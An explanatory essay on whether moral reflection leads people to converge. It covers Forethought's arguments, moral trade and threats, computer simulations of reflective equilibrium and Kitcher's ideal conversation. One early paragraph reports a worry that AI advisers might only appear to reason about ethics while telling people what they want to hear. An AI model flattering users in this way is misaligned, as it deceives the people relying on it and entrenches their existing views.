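Good advice changes little if people don't want it. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect many people to treat AI advisers the same way, such as by asking them to reason only within a particular religion. Others might hear the conclusion and ignore it. For example, you might suspect that after countless years of reflection you could no longer justify spending more on your partner than on a stranger, and still buy your partner a birthday present. Explaining the reasons might not help if they are as remote from our concerns as online privacy would have been from a Sumerian priest's.

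Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, distinguishes learning from becoming. He thinks AI can help people acquire accurate beliefs very quickly, but that their values change at a human pace. If he is right, AI advisers might clear up factual disputes long before they had much effect on disputes about values.

The advice could also be bad. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* of April 2026, Moorhouse takes seriously the worry that AI systems will only appear to reason about ethics while telling people what they want to hear. A skill is easier to train when there are many uncontroversial right answers to learn from, and ethics has few. Such advisers would leave everyone more confident in the view they started with.

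A blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog wants to hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. People would then not need to be motivated by the right conclusions. But AIs that started with different values or methods might diverge as people do, and someone would still have to decide which to trust.

Some people hope that wealth will make everyone more altruistic. A second house usually matters less to its owner than the first, while saving a thousandth life does as much good as the first. So people with even a weak concern for others should eventually spend most of any extra money on helping them. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that some selfish wants have no limit, such as the wish to own more galaxies than a rival. They also estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their wealth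 could earn. But billionaires reinvest most of their income, which weakens this evidence. Forethought puts their giving at perhaps 20% to 50% of what they spend.

OscarD, a commenter on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of the essay, proposes another route to convergence. Most people may never look for moral truth, but over many generations they could absorb the views of the few who do. Moorhouse answers that this works only if better views are also more persuasive, and that bad ideas may spread more easily. OscarD replies that the truth-seekers would still provide some push in the right direction unless true views were less catchy than false ones. In the walking model, a small steady pull is enough to stop people drifting ever further apart. But the truth-seekers would first have to agree with one another, and whether they would is the question at issue.

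### A dilemma for realists and anti-realists

Forethought's main argument against convergence is meant to work whether or not there are moral truths independent of what people think. If there are, reflection might lead everyone to them, but they need not match what people want, so the correct view would probably strike most of us as strange, even alien. People might then accept it without acting on it. Some philosophers think that believing an act is wrong always makes a person less willing to do it. If they are right, people might instead avoid learning a truth that would turn them against what they now care about.

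This half of the dilemma is the weaker one, because realism leaves people's motivation to do what is best uncertain but doesn't make it unlikely. A view that seems alien to one generation can seem obvious to people who grow up with it, as happened with Americans' acceptance of interracial marriage. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves allow that, on strong forms of realism, reflection could create the desire to do what is best in people who lacked it.

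If there are no independent moral truths, the gap between morality and motivation shrinks, but agreement becomes harder to explain. Moorhouse and MacAskill concentrate on subjectivism, the view that what is good depends on a person's own attitudes. In its simplest version, one outcome is better than another if you prefer it, and people's preferences conflict. More careful subjectivists say that what matters is what you would prefer after ideal reflection. But ethics involves many open choices, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call "free parameters". People must decide what makes a life go well, whether natural beauty matters when nobody enjoys it, and how much of one good makes up for the loss of another. They must also decide how to reflect, including how much weight to give intuitions against simple principles, and how far from their present views they are willing to go.

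Moorhouse and MacAskill find the common view that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs less plausible than it first appears. If ethics has many open choices, shared human preferences are too vague to settle them all. If something outside us settles them, such as the strength of the arguments or the nature of good experiences, it might also influence aliens and AIs.

### Two utilitarians who disagree

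Suppose Helen and David both become classical utilitarians, so they think the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of pleasure minus suffering. They agree about all the facts, including which physical structures produce which experiences and what resources each requires. But Helen thinks the best experience is a calm bliss without thoughts, and David thinks it is the delight of understanding something difficult. For each unit of resources, Helen scores bliss at 100 and understanding at 1, and David does the reverse. If all future resources go to producing bliss, the outcome is the best possible by Helen's scores, but by David's it is only 1% as good as the best possible.

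If pleasure were a single feeling that varied only in strength, people could settle disagreements about how pleasures compare by measuring them. The philosopher Derek Parfit doubted that it is a single feeling. He could find no distinctive quality shared by quenching a great thirst, listening to music, solving an intellectual problem and knowing that one's child is happy.

One reply is that Helen and David could rank experiences by how strongly people are drawn to them. Forethought points out that people often value experiences that don't attract them, such as hard exercise, and can crave experiences they don't value. Helen and David could still agree to use attraction as their measure, but if subjectivism is true, neither would be making a mistake by refusing.

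The disagreement also matters much less if the scores are closer. If Helen scored understanding at 90, she would hardly mind a future full of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that, given the same resources, the vast majority of experiences are probably worth less than half as much as the best ones. But on a subjectivist view, that gap depends on what people care about, and many people would be delighted with a world full of either experience. The argument applies best to people with very exact ideals, and it is unclear how many would have such ideals after reflection.

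Some commenters told Moorhouse and MacAskill that after reflecting they would still want other people, especially people like themselves, to get what they want. This would bring people's aims closer together even without moral truths. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the commenters' confidence to a six-year-old's certainty that a classmate will be a best friend for life, because reflection could change both the commenters and the people they care about almost beyond recognition.

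### Which idealised self has authority?

Helen and David might try each other's favourite experience and see whether either changes their mind. But if David came back from a month of bliss convinced that nothing else mattered, he could have discovered something or become addicted. The philosopher Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, thinks subjectivists have no easy way to tell the two apart.

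Carlsmith criticizes the view that you should value whatever an ideal version of you would value. The view is appealing because it lets people be wrong about their own values without requiring moral truths independent of them. For example, a man who adores his robot dog because he thinks it is conscious would care about it less if he knew it wasn't. But the view's defenders have to say what makes a version of you ideal, and Carlsmith finds problems with each answer.

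Full information is the most obvious requirement for ideal reflection, but a being that knew everything would be more like a god than an improved human. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light rather than happy puppies. This version calls choosing the puppies a terrible mistake, but can't explain why in terms the present Carlsmith would understand. He can't tell whether it sees something precious that he has missed or its values have simply become alien to his. Learning the same facts in a different order might also have given it different values, so even one person's reflection may have no single outcome.

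You could use your present attitudes to decide which kind of reflection counts. But they may conflict, and you may be wrong about how to reflect as well as about what to value. Letting your ideal self decide is circular, like using the best voting system to choose the best voting system. It is also not enough for the person who emerges to approve of the process, since successful brainwashing could produce the same approval.

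Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are only possible advisers, and that we decide how far to follow them. Even if every reasonable method of reflection led to the same idealised self, he could still reject that self's values. For subjectivists, then, agreement among everyone's idealised selves would not by itself give anyone a reason to adopt the agreed view. A drawback of this freedom is that a slaveholder could have used it to dismiss a wiser version of himself who freed his slaves.

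None of the ideal selves that Carlsmith finds plausible would want to torture cats or devote their resources to eating bricks, so they can agree on what to avoid even if they disagree about what is best. A realist can go further and say that reflection has authority when it leads to the truth, but realists still need a way to recognise which kinds of reflection do so.

### Partial convergence and moral trade

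Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about a future in which only some people, perhaps as few as one in a million, reach the correct view and then bargain with everyone else. The philosopher Toby Ord calls such bargains moral trade. Someone who hates litter might agree to start recycling if a neighbour who cares about recycling stops dropping litter, and both would think the world had improved. On a larger scale, environmentalists could keep the Earth while utilitarians settled distant galaxies.

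Helen and David can trade too. If each controls half of all resources and devotes it to their own favourite experience, each gets 50.5% of what they think possible. If both value an experience that combines calm with understanding 80% as much as their favourite, they can put everything into that instead, and each gets 80% without changing their mind.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), which MacAskill wrote with Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor, notes that this kind of trade can at best roughly double what two equal parties who always want more would have had alone. The gain will often be smaller, because the same experience or society is rarely close to ideal for both. Two groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

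If people in a large group share even a weak concern, they can gain far more by pooling their resources than by spending them separately. For example, a million people might each have one unit of resources. A unit spent on a private project is worth 1,000 to its owner and nothing to anyone else, while a unit spent on a shared good, such as new societies of happy people, is worth 1 to everyone. If they all fund the shared good, each person gets 1,000,000 in value instead of 1,000.

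| What everyone else does | Value to you if you fund your own project | Value to you if you fund the shared good |
|---|---|---|
| Funds private projects | 1,000 | 1 |
| Funds the shared good | 1,000,999 | 1,000,000 |

Everyone is a thousand times better off if they all fund the shared good than if they all fund their own projects. But each person does better still by keeping their own unit while the others contribute. Governments usually deal with this problem by taxing people, and Forethought found it surprisingly hard to design a voluntary scheme that would solve it, even with very advanced technology. The trade also works only if enough people take part. If only 500 people shared power, the shared good would be worth 500 to each of them, and they would all prefer their own projects.

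This example weakens the earlier worry about motivation. People who care a thousand times more about their own projects than about the common good could still agree to spend everything on the common good. Their shared values then matter more than how altruistic they are. But they might share a wish to punish wrongdoers harshly, or bargain only with people like themselves. A nationalist who values a unit spent on the nation at 0.01, and one spent on humanity at 0.0001, gains ten times as much from a bargain with a billion compatriots as from one with ten billion people worldwide.

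Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor also admit that most people today seem to give away a fairly fixed share of their money, and rarely give much more when they learn how much good it could do. If this continues, people won't spend more on the shared good when bargains make it cheaper.

Trade also depends on who has power. If 1% of people hold the correct view, a ruling group of ten chosen at random has about a 90% chance of containing none of them. OscarD notes that a small group could, by luck, contain an unusually large share of them. But trade lets even a few of them achieve a lot, so the risk of having none matters more than the chance of having many, and MacAskill agrees. Majorities could also ban what a minority values most, and earlier decisions could lock in a future that leaves little to bargain over.

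### How threats undermine trade

Bargaining allows threats as well as offers. Suppose one group cares about animals and another does not. The second group could threaten to torment billions of animals unless the first hands over resources. If the first group gives in, it has fewer resources for what it values. If it refuses and the second group carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, the first group would have been better off if the second had not existed.

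Even a few such threats could do great damage. Forethought considers a future in which people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats. If the other 99% produces good outcomes, and good and bad outcomes count equally, the total is 99 − 1 = 98 out of 100. If bad outcomes count 100 times as much as good ones, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than nothing. The 1% is only an illustration, and researchers have published little on how common such threats might be, partly because publicity could encourage them.

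Laws against blackmail might help, but people with different values may not agree on which threats to ban. Those who care about the correct moral view may also be less willing than their rivals to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1% of what it could. The arguments about compromise helped raise his estimate to between 5% and 10%, leaving aside futures with vast amounts of suffering. This is a personal guess, and it depends heavily on his assumption that only a narrow range of possible futures come close to the best.

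A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* asked why anyone should aim for a target that Moorhouse and MacAskill expect to miss. The reader would rather improve the institutions and habits that help a society move reliably towards something better. Moorhouse says in the same thread that a future with only a tiny fraction of the greatest possible value could still be wildly better than the present. People can work towards a future like that if they agree about familiar evils such as disease and torture, even if Helen and David never agree about bliss.

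## Computer models of moral reflection

Philosophers can program a simplified version of moral reflection and run it thousands of times. This lets them study how moral views might change over periods too long to observe, such as a thousand years. The programs contain imaginary people, called agents, who revise their views according to exact rules. Researchers can then count how often agents who start with different views end up agreeing.

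### Kelly and McGrath's objection

The models address an old objection to reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's judgments and principles fit together. In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued that even if each person's reflection has only one possible outcome, people who start from different judgments can follow the method perfectly and still reach different views, perhaps radically different ones. On this line of thought, a good method of inquiry should bring rational people's views together over time. Their extreme case is someone who begins with the firm judgment that killing at random is morally required. The standard account allows that judgment as a starting point, and the person may still hold it at the end.

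Kelly and McGrath suggested that people should start only from judgments they are justified in holding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of reflective equilibrium reject this because reflection is supposed to settle which judgments are justified. T.M. Scanlon replied instead that two people who reach different equilibria should find where their reasoning diverged and ask who made the better decision there. If neither did, both views may be equally justified. Rawls accepted that even one person might have several possible equilibria, and set the question aside.

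Scanlon's reply defends reflective equilibrium as a way of justifying views, but it doesn't support the hope that moral reasoning leads to the same conclusions from every starting point. Whether that hope is justified depends on how often equilibria differ and by how much, and most descriptions of the method were too vague for anyone to work this out.

### Scoring an agent's views

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into rules a computer can follow. An agent considers a fixed list of sentences, each of which she can accept, reject or leave open. A fixed set of valid arguments determines which sentences follow from which. Her commitments, *C*, are her current judgments about the sentences. Her theory, *T*, is a set of principles drawn from the same list. The theory must be consistent, but her commitments may contain a contradiction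 she hasn't noticed, as long as she doesn't accept both a sentence and its denial.

A single score measures how good her overall view is:

*Z* = *a*·*A*(*C*, *T*) + *s*·*S*(*T*) + *f*·*F*(*C*|*C*₀)

*C*₀ stands for the commitments she started with. The weights *a*, *s* and *f* add up to 1, and each of the three measures has a maximum of 1.

Account, *A*, measures how well the theory fits her judgments. For each sentence, she pays a penalty of 1 if her judgment contradicts what the theory implies, 1 if she has a judgment and the theory implies nothing, and 0.3 if the theory implies something on which she has no judgment. If the penalties add up to *d* and the list has *N* sentences (not counting denials), then

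*A* = 1 − (*d*/*N*)²

Systematicity, *S*, rewards a theory that implies a lot from a few principles. If it has *p* principles and implies *q* sentences, including the principles themselves, then

*S* = 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*q*)²

A theory with one principle therefore scores 1, and an empty theory scores 0. Faithfulness, *F*, measures loyalty to the starting judgments. She pays a penalty of 1 for each one she drops or reverses, and nothing for adding new ones. If these penalties add up to *e*, then

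*F* = 1 − (*e*/*N*)²

The agent improves her view in alternating steps. She first keeps her commitments fixed and searches all consistent theories for the one that gives the highest *Z*. Then she keeps that theory fixed and searches all possible sets of commitments in the same way. She repeats the two steps until neither changes her view, which is then called a fixed point. She always reaches one because every change raises *Z*, so she can never return to an earlier view, and the number of possible views is finite.

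A fixed point is not always ideal. Beisbart and his coauthors call a fixed point a "full" equilibrium only if no other view scores higher and its theory implies all of the agent's commitments and nothing else.

### A trolley example

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the process with four sentences:

1. A judge must not have an innocent person executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
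2. A bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five.
3. A bystander must not push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path to save five workers.
4. A person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else.

The agent initially accepts the first three sentences and has no view on the fourth. The fourth is a general principle that implies the verdicts about the judge and the bridge, but it also implies that the bystander may not divert the trolley. Freivogel gives account a weight of 0.55, systematicity 0.35 and faithfulness 0.10.

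The agent could adopt her three judgments as three separate principles. That theory fits them almost perfectly, but it isn't very systematic, and her score would be 0.909. The general principle does better. It contradicts her judgment about the bystander (a penalty of 1) and is itself a sentence on which she has no judgment (0.3), so *A* = 1 − (1.3/4)² = 0.894. Systematicity and faithfulness are both 1, and her score is

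*Z* = 0.55 × 0.894 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.942

She adopts the principle and then reconsiders her judgments. If she accepts everything the principle implies, account rises to 1. She has reversed one starting judgment out of a possible four, so faithfulness falls to 1 − (1/4)² = 0.9375.

| The agent's view | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three judgments, adopted as three principles | 0.994 | 0.750 | 1 | 0.909 |
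| The same judgments, with the general principle | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| The general principle and all that it implies | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

No further change raises her score, so she ends by denying that the bystander may divert the trolley. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose 2008 article inspired the example, came to the same conclusion. Most people who hear the story disagree, and the model cannot show who is right, because no sentence in it is marked as true. A high score means that a view is tidy, fits together and stays fairly close to where it started.

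### How often agents agree

To see how often agents reach the same view, Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven unnamed sentences. For each set he drew two random collections of starting judgments, which gave 26,000 cases. The agent could reach at least one full equilibrium in 13,621 cases, and exactly one in 10,440 of those (77%). Kelly and McGrath therefore granted more than they needed to when they accepted that a single person's reflection has one outcome, since even in this simple setting the agent could reach more than one equilibrium in the other 23%.

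Agreement between two agents was rarer. In 2,444 pairs, each agent had exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of these pairs (about 27%), both agents reached the same one. Freivogel considers this respectable for agents with random starting points, but he expects complete agreement to be less likely with a third or fourth agent.

People can agree on a lot without agreeing on everything, so Freivogel also counted how often two agents' views were compatible, meaning that one person could hold both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Part of this rise came from agents resolving their own contradictions rather than moving closer to each other. Two sets of judgments are automatically incompatible if either contradicts itself, and many of the random starting sets did. A second measure, which compares views sentence by sentence on a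 scale from 0 to 1, rose more modestly, from an average of 0.46 to 0.57.

Reflection also led 17% of the pairs of agents that began with compatible views to end with incompatible ones. This happened when the only theories that could cover both agents' judgments were long and unsystematic, so each agent chose a neater theory that conflicted with the other's.

Some critics fear that reflective equilibrium can justify almost any outlook. Freivogel tested this by taking 30 sets of arguments and starting an agent from every possible collection of judgments, 2,186 for each set. Per set, a median of 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but they led to a median of only 22 different equilibria. The result resembles the philosopher Michael DePaul's 2013 prediction that reflection would lead people to a small number of significantly different moral views rather than to one.

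However, the reduction applies to whole outlooks, not to single judgments. In all 30 sets of arguments, every sentence was part of some full equilibrium, and so was its denial. If one of the seven sentences said that slavery is wrong, some agents would have ended up accepting it and others rejecting it, all in full equilibrium. A single starting point almost never led to this range of outcomes, since only 8 of 30,879 runs had outcomes that between them included every sentence and its denial.

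### Why simplicity brings agents together

Freivogel repeated the simulations with other weights. The table's second column covers only pairs in which each agent had a single full equilibrium.

| Weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness | Pairs reaching the same view | Compatible pairs, start to end | Typical number of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18% to 57% | 16 |
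| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7% to 31% | 22 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 24% | 13% to 30% | 33 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 31% | 5% to 31% | 32 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13% to 23% | 55 |

Agents agreed most when they gave the most weight to systematicity, and least when they gave little weight to it and a lot to their starting judgments. Freivogel explains that few theories derive a great deal from very few principles, so agents that insist on such theories have a small set to choose from. Critics of reflective equilibrium have often overlooked this cause of convergence. But such agreement is evidence of moral truth only if we have a separate reason to think that moral truth is simple.

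The study's design also favours convergence more than it first appears to. Freivogel leaves out the nearly half of the 26,000 cases that never reached a full equilibrium, because views that can still be improved can't fairly count against the method. That is reasonable for judging the method at its best, but real people may spend most of their lives with such views. Freivogel also chose his main weights because they helped agents reach full equilibria.

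More importantly, both agents in a pair always had the same weights and accepted the same arguments. Suppose a second person begins with the same three judgments about trolleys but uses the weights in the last row of the table. She keeps all three judgments, for a score of 0.975, whereas the general principle would give her only 0.973. She and Freivogel's agent began with the same judgments, knew the same arguments and made no mistakes, yet they disagree about the bystander. How much to value simplicity is one of the open choices in ethics that Moorhouse and MacAskill expect to keep people from agreeing.

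It is uncertain how far the figures would hold in other settings. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024) compared four versions of the model across a wide range of settings and found that their behaviour depended crucially on the details of the set-up. It drew no general conclusion about how well any version performs.

### Judging one case at a time

In Beisbart and his coauthors' model, an agent surveys every possible theory before choosing one. Baumgaertner and Lassiter built a model in which agents instead encounter cases one at a time, as people do when someone thinks up a new example.

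In their model, a case is a string of answers to yes/no questions. For example, if the topic is when it is wrong to break one's word, the questions might be whether the speaker said "I promise", whether someone relied on the promise, whether it would be easy to keep, and whether it was in writing. A spoken promise that was easy to keep and that someone relied on is then YYYN. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the share of answers by which another case may differ and still fall under the rule. Under a rule with YYYN as its central case and a tolerance of one answer in four, breaking one's word is wrong in that case and in the four cases that differ from it by one answer.

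Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them. When the intuition and her rule agree, or when she has no intuition, she files the case and moves on. When they conflict, she has four options: change the central case, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition, or postpone the case and return to it later without the intuition. She may not change her rule in a way that overturns a case she has already decided.

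Two agents who start with the same rule can come to disagree after resolving a single conflict between the rule and their feelings. Suppose both hold the rule about promises and meet the case NYYY, an easy written undertaking that someone relied on, made without the word "promise". The rule doesn't condemn breaking this undertaking, because the case differs from the central case in two answers, but both agents feel that the rule should. One changes her central case to NYYN and the other changes hers to YYYY, and each new rule covers the case. Next they consider NNYN, a casual remark that nobody relied on. The first agent condemns going back on it, because it differs from her central case in only one answer, but the second doesn't, because it differs from hers in three.

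Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran the process with ten agents at a time and cases of five questions each. This allows 128 equilibria, not counting trivial rules that cover everything or nothing. They varied what the agents had in common and counted how many different equilibria the ten agents reached.

| What the agents shared | How far they diverged |
|---|---|
| Few features, and no common starting rule | Nearly ten different equilibria on average |
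| A starting rule | Fewer equilibria, but more as the agents had more intuitions |
| A starting rule and a ranking of which features matter most | Slightly fewer |
| A starting rule and a strong habit of changing the tolerance | Fewer still, though some agents ended with rules that covered no case at all |
| A starting rule and a strong habit of changing the central case | No better than choosing among the four options at random, unless at least half of the cases came with intuitions |
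| A starting rule, habits, ranking, number of intuitions and order of cases | Few equilibria, and sometimes only one |
| Intuitions organised around a key feature | Fewer equilibria, but only if no more than about a tenth of the cases came with intuitions |

If ten agents each picked one of the 128 equilibria at random, they would pick between nine and ten different ones on average. Agents with different starting rules therefore did little better than chance at reaching the same view. Many of their disagreements were also large. Even agents that started with the same rule and considered the cases in the same order usually ended with rules that did not overlap much.

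More intuitions led to more disagreement, even though intuitions are the model's evidence, because each intuition can conflict with the agent's rule. Each conflict is another chance for two agents to choose differently, and their later choices depend on their earlier ones. Philosophers call this path dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on the order of the steps as well as on the starting point and the evidence.

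Baumgaertner and Lassiter say their simplifications make it easier for each agent to reach an equilibrium, but one simplification probably also makes it harder for agents to reach the same equilibrium. Their agents can never reconsider a case, whereas on Rawls's account a person can revise any judgment. If reconsidering were possible, the agent who condemned going back on a casual remark might later have changed that judgment and moved closer to the other agent. The model is therefore better evidence that careful people can diverge from a shared starting point than of how often they would.

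The two models seem to give opposite results because their agents start from different places. Most of Freivogel's agents started far apart, so they had room to move closer, whereas agents who start with the same rule can only stay together or separate. Even within his simulations, agreement rose most among agents who began with the least in common, and some compatible pairs split. Together, the models suggest that reflection can reduce differences between people with very different views and create differences between people who began by agreeing. Neither result fits the idea that moral reasoning leads everyone to the same view.

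### Three ways of getting stuck

The arithmetic of the trolley example works for any four sentences that are related in the same way. An ancient landowner might believe that nobody may own a fellow citizen, that nobody may own a child whose parents have sold it, and that victors may own captives taken in war. The general principle is that nobody may own another person. With weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, he adopts the principle and gives up his belief about captives, just as the agent in the trolley example gave up her judgment about the bystander. With other weights, he keeps his belief about captives.

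Suppose the weights are 0.70 for account, 0.20 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The landowner now cares more about fitting his judgments, so he adopts all three judgments as separate principles. They imply that the general principle is false, and he accepts this too. He then stops, with a score of 0.950. The view that condemns all slavery would score 0.994, but he can't reach it one step at a time, because changing only his theory would lower his score to 0.825 and changing only his judgments would lower it to 0.769. He is at a fixed point that isn't the best view available to him, and he would have to change both his theory and his judgments at once to leave it.

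Beisbart and colleagues found that this was uncommon in small examples. In 500 runs from random starting judgments, 95% of the fixed points had the highest possible score. In another 500 runs with random weights, 88% did. The landowner might escape if somebody described the whole rival outlook to him, so that he could compare it with his own.

Chance can also decide where an agent ends up. In one of their examples, an agent starts with five judgments and can explain them with either of two incompatible principles. Each principle implies three of the judgments, contradicts a fourth and is silent on the fifth. The two principles score equally, so the computer picks one at random. That choice determines which of her initial judgments the agent rejects, and she is fully content with the result either way. More reflection of the same kind would not help her, because neither view is better by her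 own standards. But if she knew the choice had been random, she would have a reason to be less confident.

The landowner's third problem is loyalty to a bad starting judgment. If his weights are 0.46, 0.10 and 0.44, defending the enslavement of captives scores 0.975 and condemning it scores 0.973. His view is then a full equilibrium, because it has the highest available score and his principles fit his judgments perfectly. Kelly and McGrath's believer in random killing could be in the same position. In the landowner's case, defending enslavement scores higher only if faithfulness has more than four times the weight of systematicity, so a modest change in the weights would lead him to condemn it.

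A lower weight for faithfulness wouldn't always help, however, because it would also make people readier to give up good judgments for a neat theory. The landowner's low weight for faithfulness led him to reject slavery, but if most people are right that the bystander may divert the trolley, the same low weight led the first agent into a mistake. We can't tell from the weights alone which starting judgments people should keep.

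### Rawls's hope for a shared political conception

Later work has applied the model to a narrower kind of agreement. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls accepted that free people will always hold different comprehensive doctrines, such as religions or general moral philosophies. He hoped they could still accept the same political conception of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own doctrine. He called this an overlapping consensus. He did not try to show that such a consensus was likely, but he seemed to assume that each doctrine would have to support the shared conception, not just be consistent with it.

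In *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, Lohse (2024) tested that assumption. His model contains 12 everyday moral judgments, four comprehensive doctrines and one political conception. Agents begin by holding only everyday judgments. Lohse randomly set whether each doctrine implies, contradicts or has no bearing on each everyday judgment. He varied how the doctrines were related to the political conception and ran the simulation 70,000 times.

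He also made the agents more like humans by letting them change only one sentence at a time. With 20 sentences, an agent that surveyed every possible set of commitments would have about 3.5 billion to consider. Under this limit, it has only about 40 at each step.

Agents accepted the political conception in 34.7% of runs on average, and in 74.5% when all four doctrines implied it. No agent accepted it when all four contradicted it or when all four were neutral. These results fit Rawls's assumption, and they make his hope look demanding, because agents failed to accept the conception in about a quarter of runs even when every doctrine supported it. One likely reason is that many agents never adopted a doctrine. Across all settings, 37% of runs ended with a theory made up only of everyday judgments.

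The result for neutral doctrines is weaker evidence than it looks. Lohse's agents had no political judgments of their own, so only a doctrine could lead them to the political conception. A real citizen may already believe that everyone deserves a fair trial, and accept a conception of justice because it explains why. Lohse recognises this and proposes giving agents both political judgments and rival conceptions to choose from. Adding judgments would probably make agreement easier, while adding rival conceptions would make it harder.

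### What the models leave out

The models are tiny. Freivogel's simulations used seven sentences, while Tanja Rechnitzer's application of reflective equilibrium to a real question, how cautious governments should be about uncertain dangers, involved more than a hundred elements. Freivogel expects larger problems to contain more ties and therefore more possible outcomes. His simulations also treat all of an agent's starting judgments as equally certain, whereas a real person would give up a hunch about trolleys long before giving up the belief that torture is wrong.

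None of the agents talk to each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who shared their rules and decisions would agree much sooner, and they point to courts, where earlier rulings bind later judges. A teacher who tells students the accepted answer to a thought experiment has a similar effect. But precedent spreads the first judge's decision whether it is good or bad. Freivogel adds that people have a reason to reconsider their own equilibrium when they discover that others have reached a very different one. He leaves open whether this would lead to consensus or polarisation, and experiments on group discussion have found both.

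The agents also never have new experiences. In the model of Beisbart and his coauthors, every sentence and argument is present from the start. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents do meet new cases, but the cases come from a fixed set, and the program assigns intuitions about them in advance. Experiences such as learning that a brother is gay or hearing a former slave describe a plantation did much to change real people's views, but the models include nothing like them.

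The landowner's case gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose he talks to a captive and becomes unsure whether victors may own the people they capture, so he drops that judgment without adopting the opposite one. If he starts again from his two remaining judgments, he adopts the principle that nobody may own another person, accepts everything it implies and reaches the maximum score of 1. He does so with all three sets of weights, including the two that had left him defending slavery.

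## Proposals to make moral inquiry a deliberate project

Abolitionists, Catholic theologians and Swiss voters helped to change moral views, but none followed an agreed method for finding out what was right. Philip Kitcher, a philosopher who sees moral progress as problem-solving, thinks a better method would have made past progress faster and more thorough, according to Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*. He and others have proposed such methods, some for people and some for computers. The proposals differ in who takes part, what they use as input, how that input is turned into a conclusion, and when the inquiry stops.

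| Proposal | Who takes part | What goes in | Rule for a conclusion | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal conversation | Everyone affected, or people who represent them | Complaints and the best available information | Everyone affected would endorse the change | Each inquiry stops at agreement, but new ones follow without end |
| Long reflection | Humanity, once it is safe from destruction | Arguments and research from many fields | None specified | When people are ready to make irreversible choices |
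| Coherent extrapolated volition | Living people, as an AI predicts they would be after reflection | Facts about people's minds | The AI acts only where their predicted wishes agree | No set end, but the AI can replace itself or shut down |
| Habermas Machine | Small groups, usually of five | Written opinions and criticisms | Ranked votes on draft statements | After one round of criticism |
| ProgressGym | Language models that stand in for people of nine centuries | Historical texts | Closeness to the values of the same or later centuries | At the twenty-first century |

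### Kitcher's ideal conversation

In *Moral Progress* (2021), Kitcher describes a conversation in which everyone the outcome might affect takes part, has the best available information, and treats the others with sympathy and as equals. It starts with a complaint from people who resent something the accepted moral rules permit. If the others agree that the complaint is urgent, they propose and try out responses until they find one that everyone affected would endorse.

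Suppose married women in England had complained in 1850 that the law gave their property to their husbands. Many real husbands would have rejected any change. But the husbands in Kitcher's conversation must know and care how the law affects their wives, so they might endorse giving wives control of their own property.

Real people often lack this sympathy. Lalumera (2025), in *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded*, points to a tension between including everyone and requiring participants to be virtuous. Any unsympathetic husband who takes part can block the reform, but if someone else imagines what sympathetic husbands would say, the result depends on who does the imagining. Future generations raise the same difficulty, since Kitcher wants the conversation to include their perspective and they can't speak for themselves.

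Kitcher nevertheless intends the method to be used in practice. He told Justice Everywhere that French president Emmanuel Macron had made a good start with the Citizens' Convention on Climate, in which 150 randomly chosen people drew up proposals for cutting emissions. The government adopted only some of the proposals, so even a well-designed conversation may have little effect on people who can ignore it.

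Kellogg (2022), in *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, quotes a documentary's account of how women won the vote: "They didn't give us the vote. We took it." One commentator in Kitcher's book similarly describes much of moral progress as a history of power rather than conversation. Kitcher can reply that he is describing how people should settle moral questions, and that shutting suffragists out of the discussion was an error people could have corrected. But his method doesn't explain how to make powerful people join a discussion they expect to lose.

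Kellogg thinks open conflict can change habits that talk alone doesn't. He credits the American doctor Jack Kevorkian with moving the debate on assisted death beyond the choice between suicide and homicide. Kevorkian went to prison in 1999 for killing a patient who wanted to die. The timing complicates Kellogg's claim, because Oregon voters had already approved a law permitting assisted death in 1994. But Kevorkian had been defying the law since 1990, so the conflict may have mattered more than his sentence.

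### Does the right method make a change progress?

A jury can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person, because the defendant's guilt doesn't depend on the verdict. In a lottery, by contrast, nobody is the right winner before the draw, so whoever wins a properly run draw is entitled to the prize. John Rawls called this pure procedural justice.

*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) interprets Kitcher as saying that a change is progressive if people would keep it through an endless series of properly conducted inquiries. The abolition of slavery can therefore count as progress even though no ideal conversation produced it. People can use this definition to decide what to do next without first knowing any independent moral truths. But it also makes moral progress like a lottery, in that nobody can object that people reached the wrong answer if they followed the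 procedure properly.

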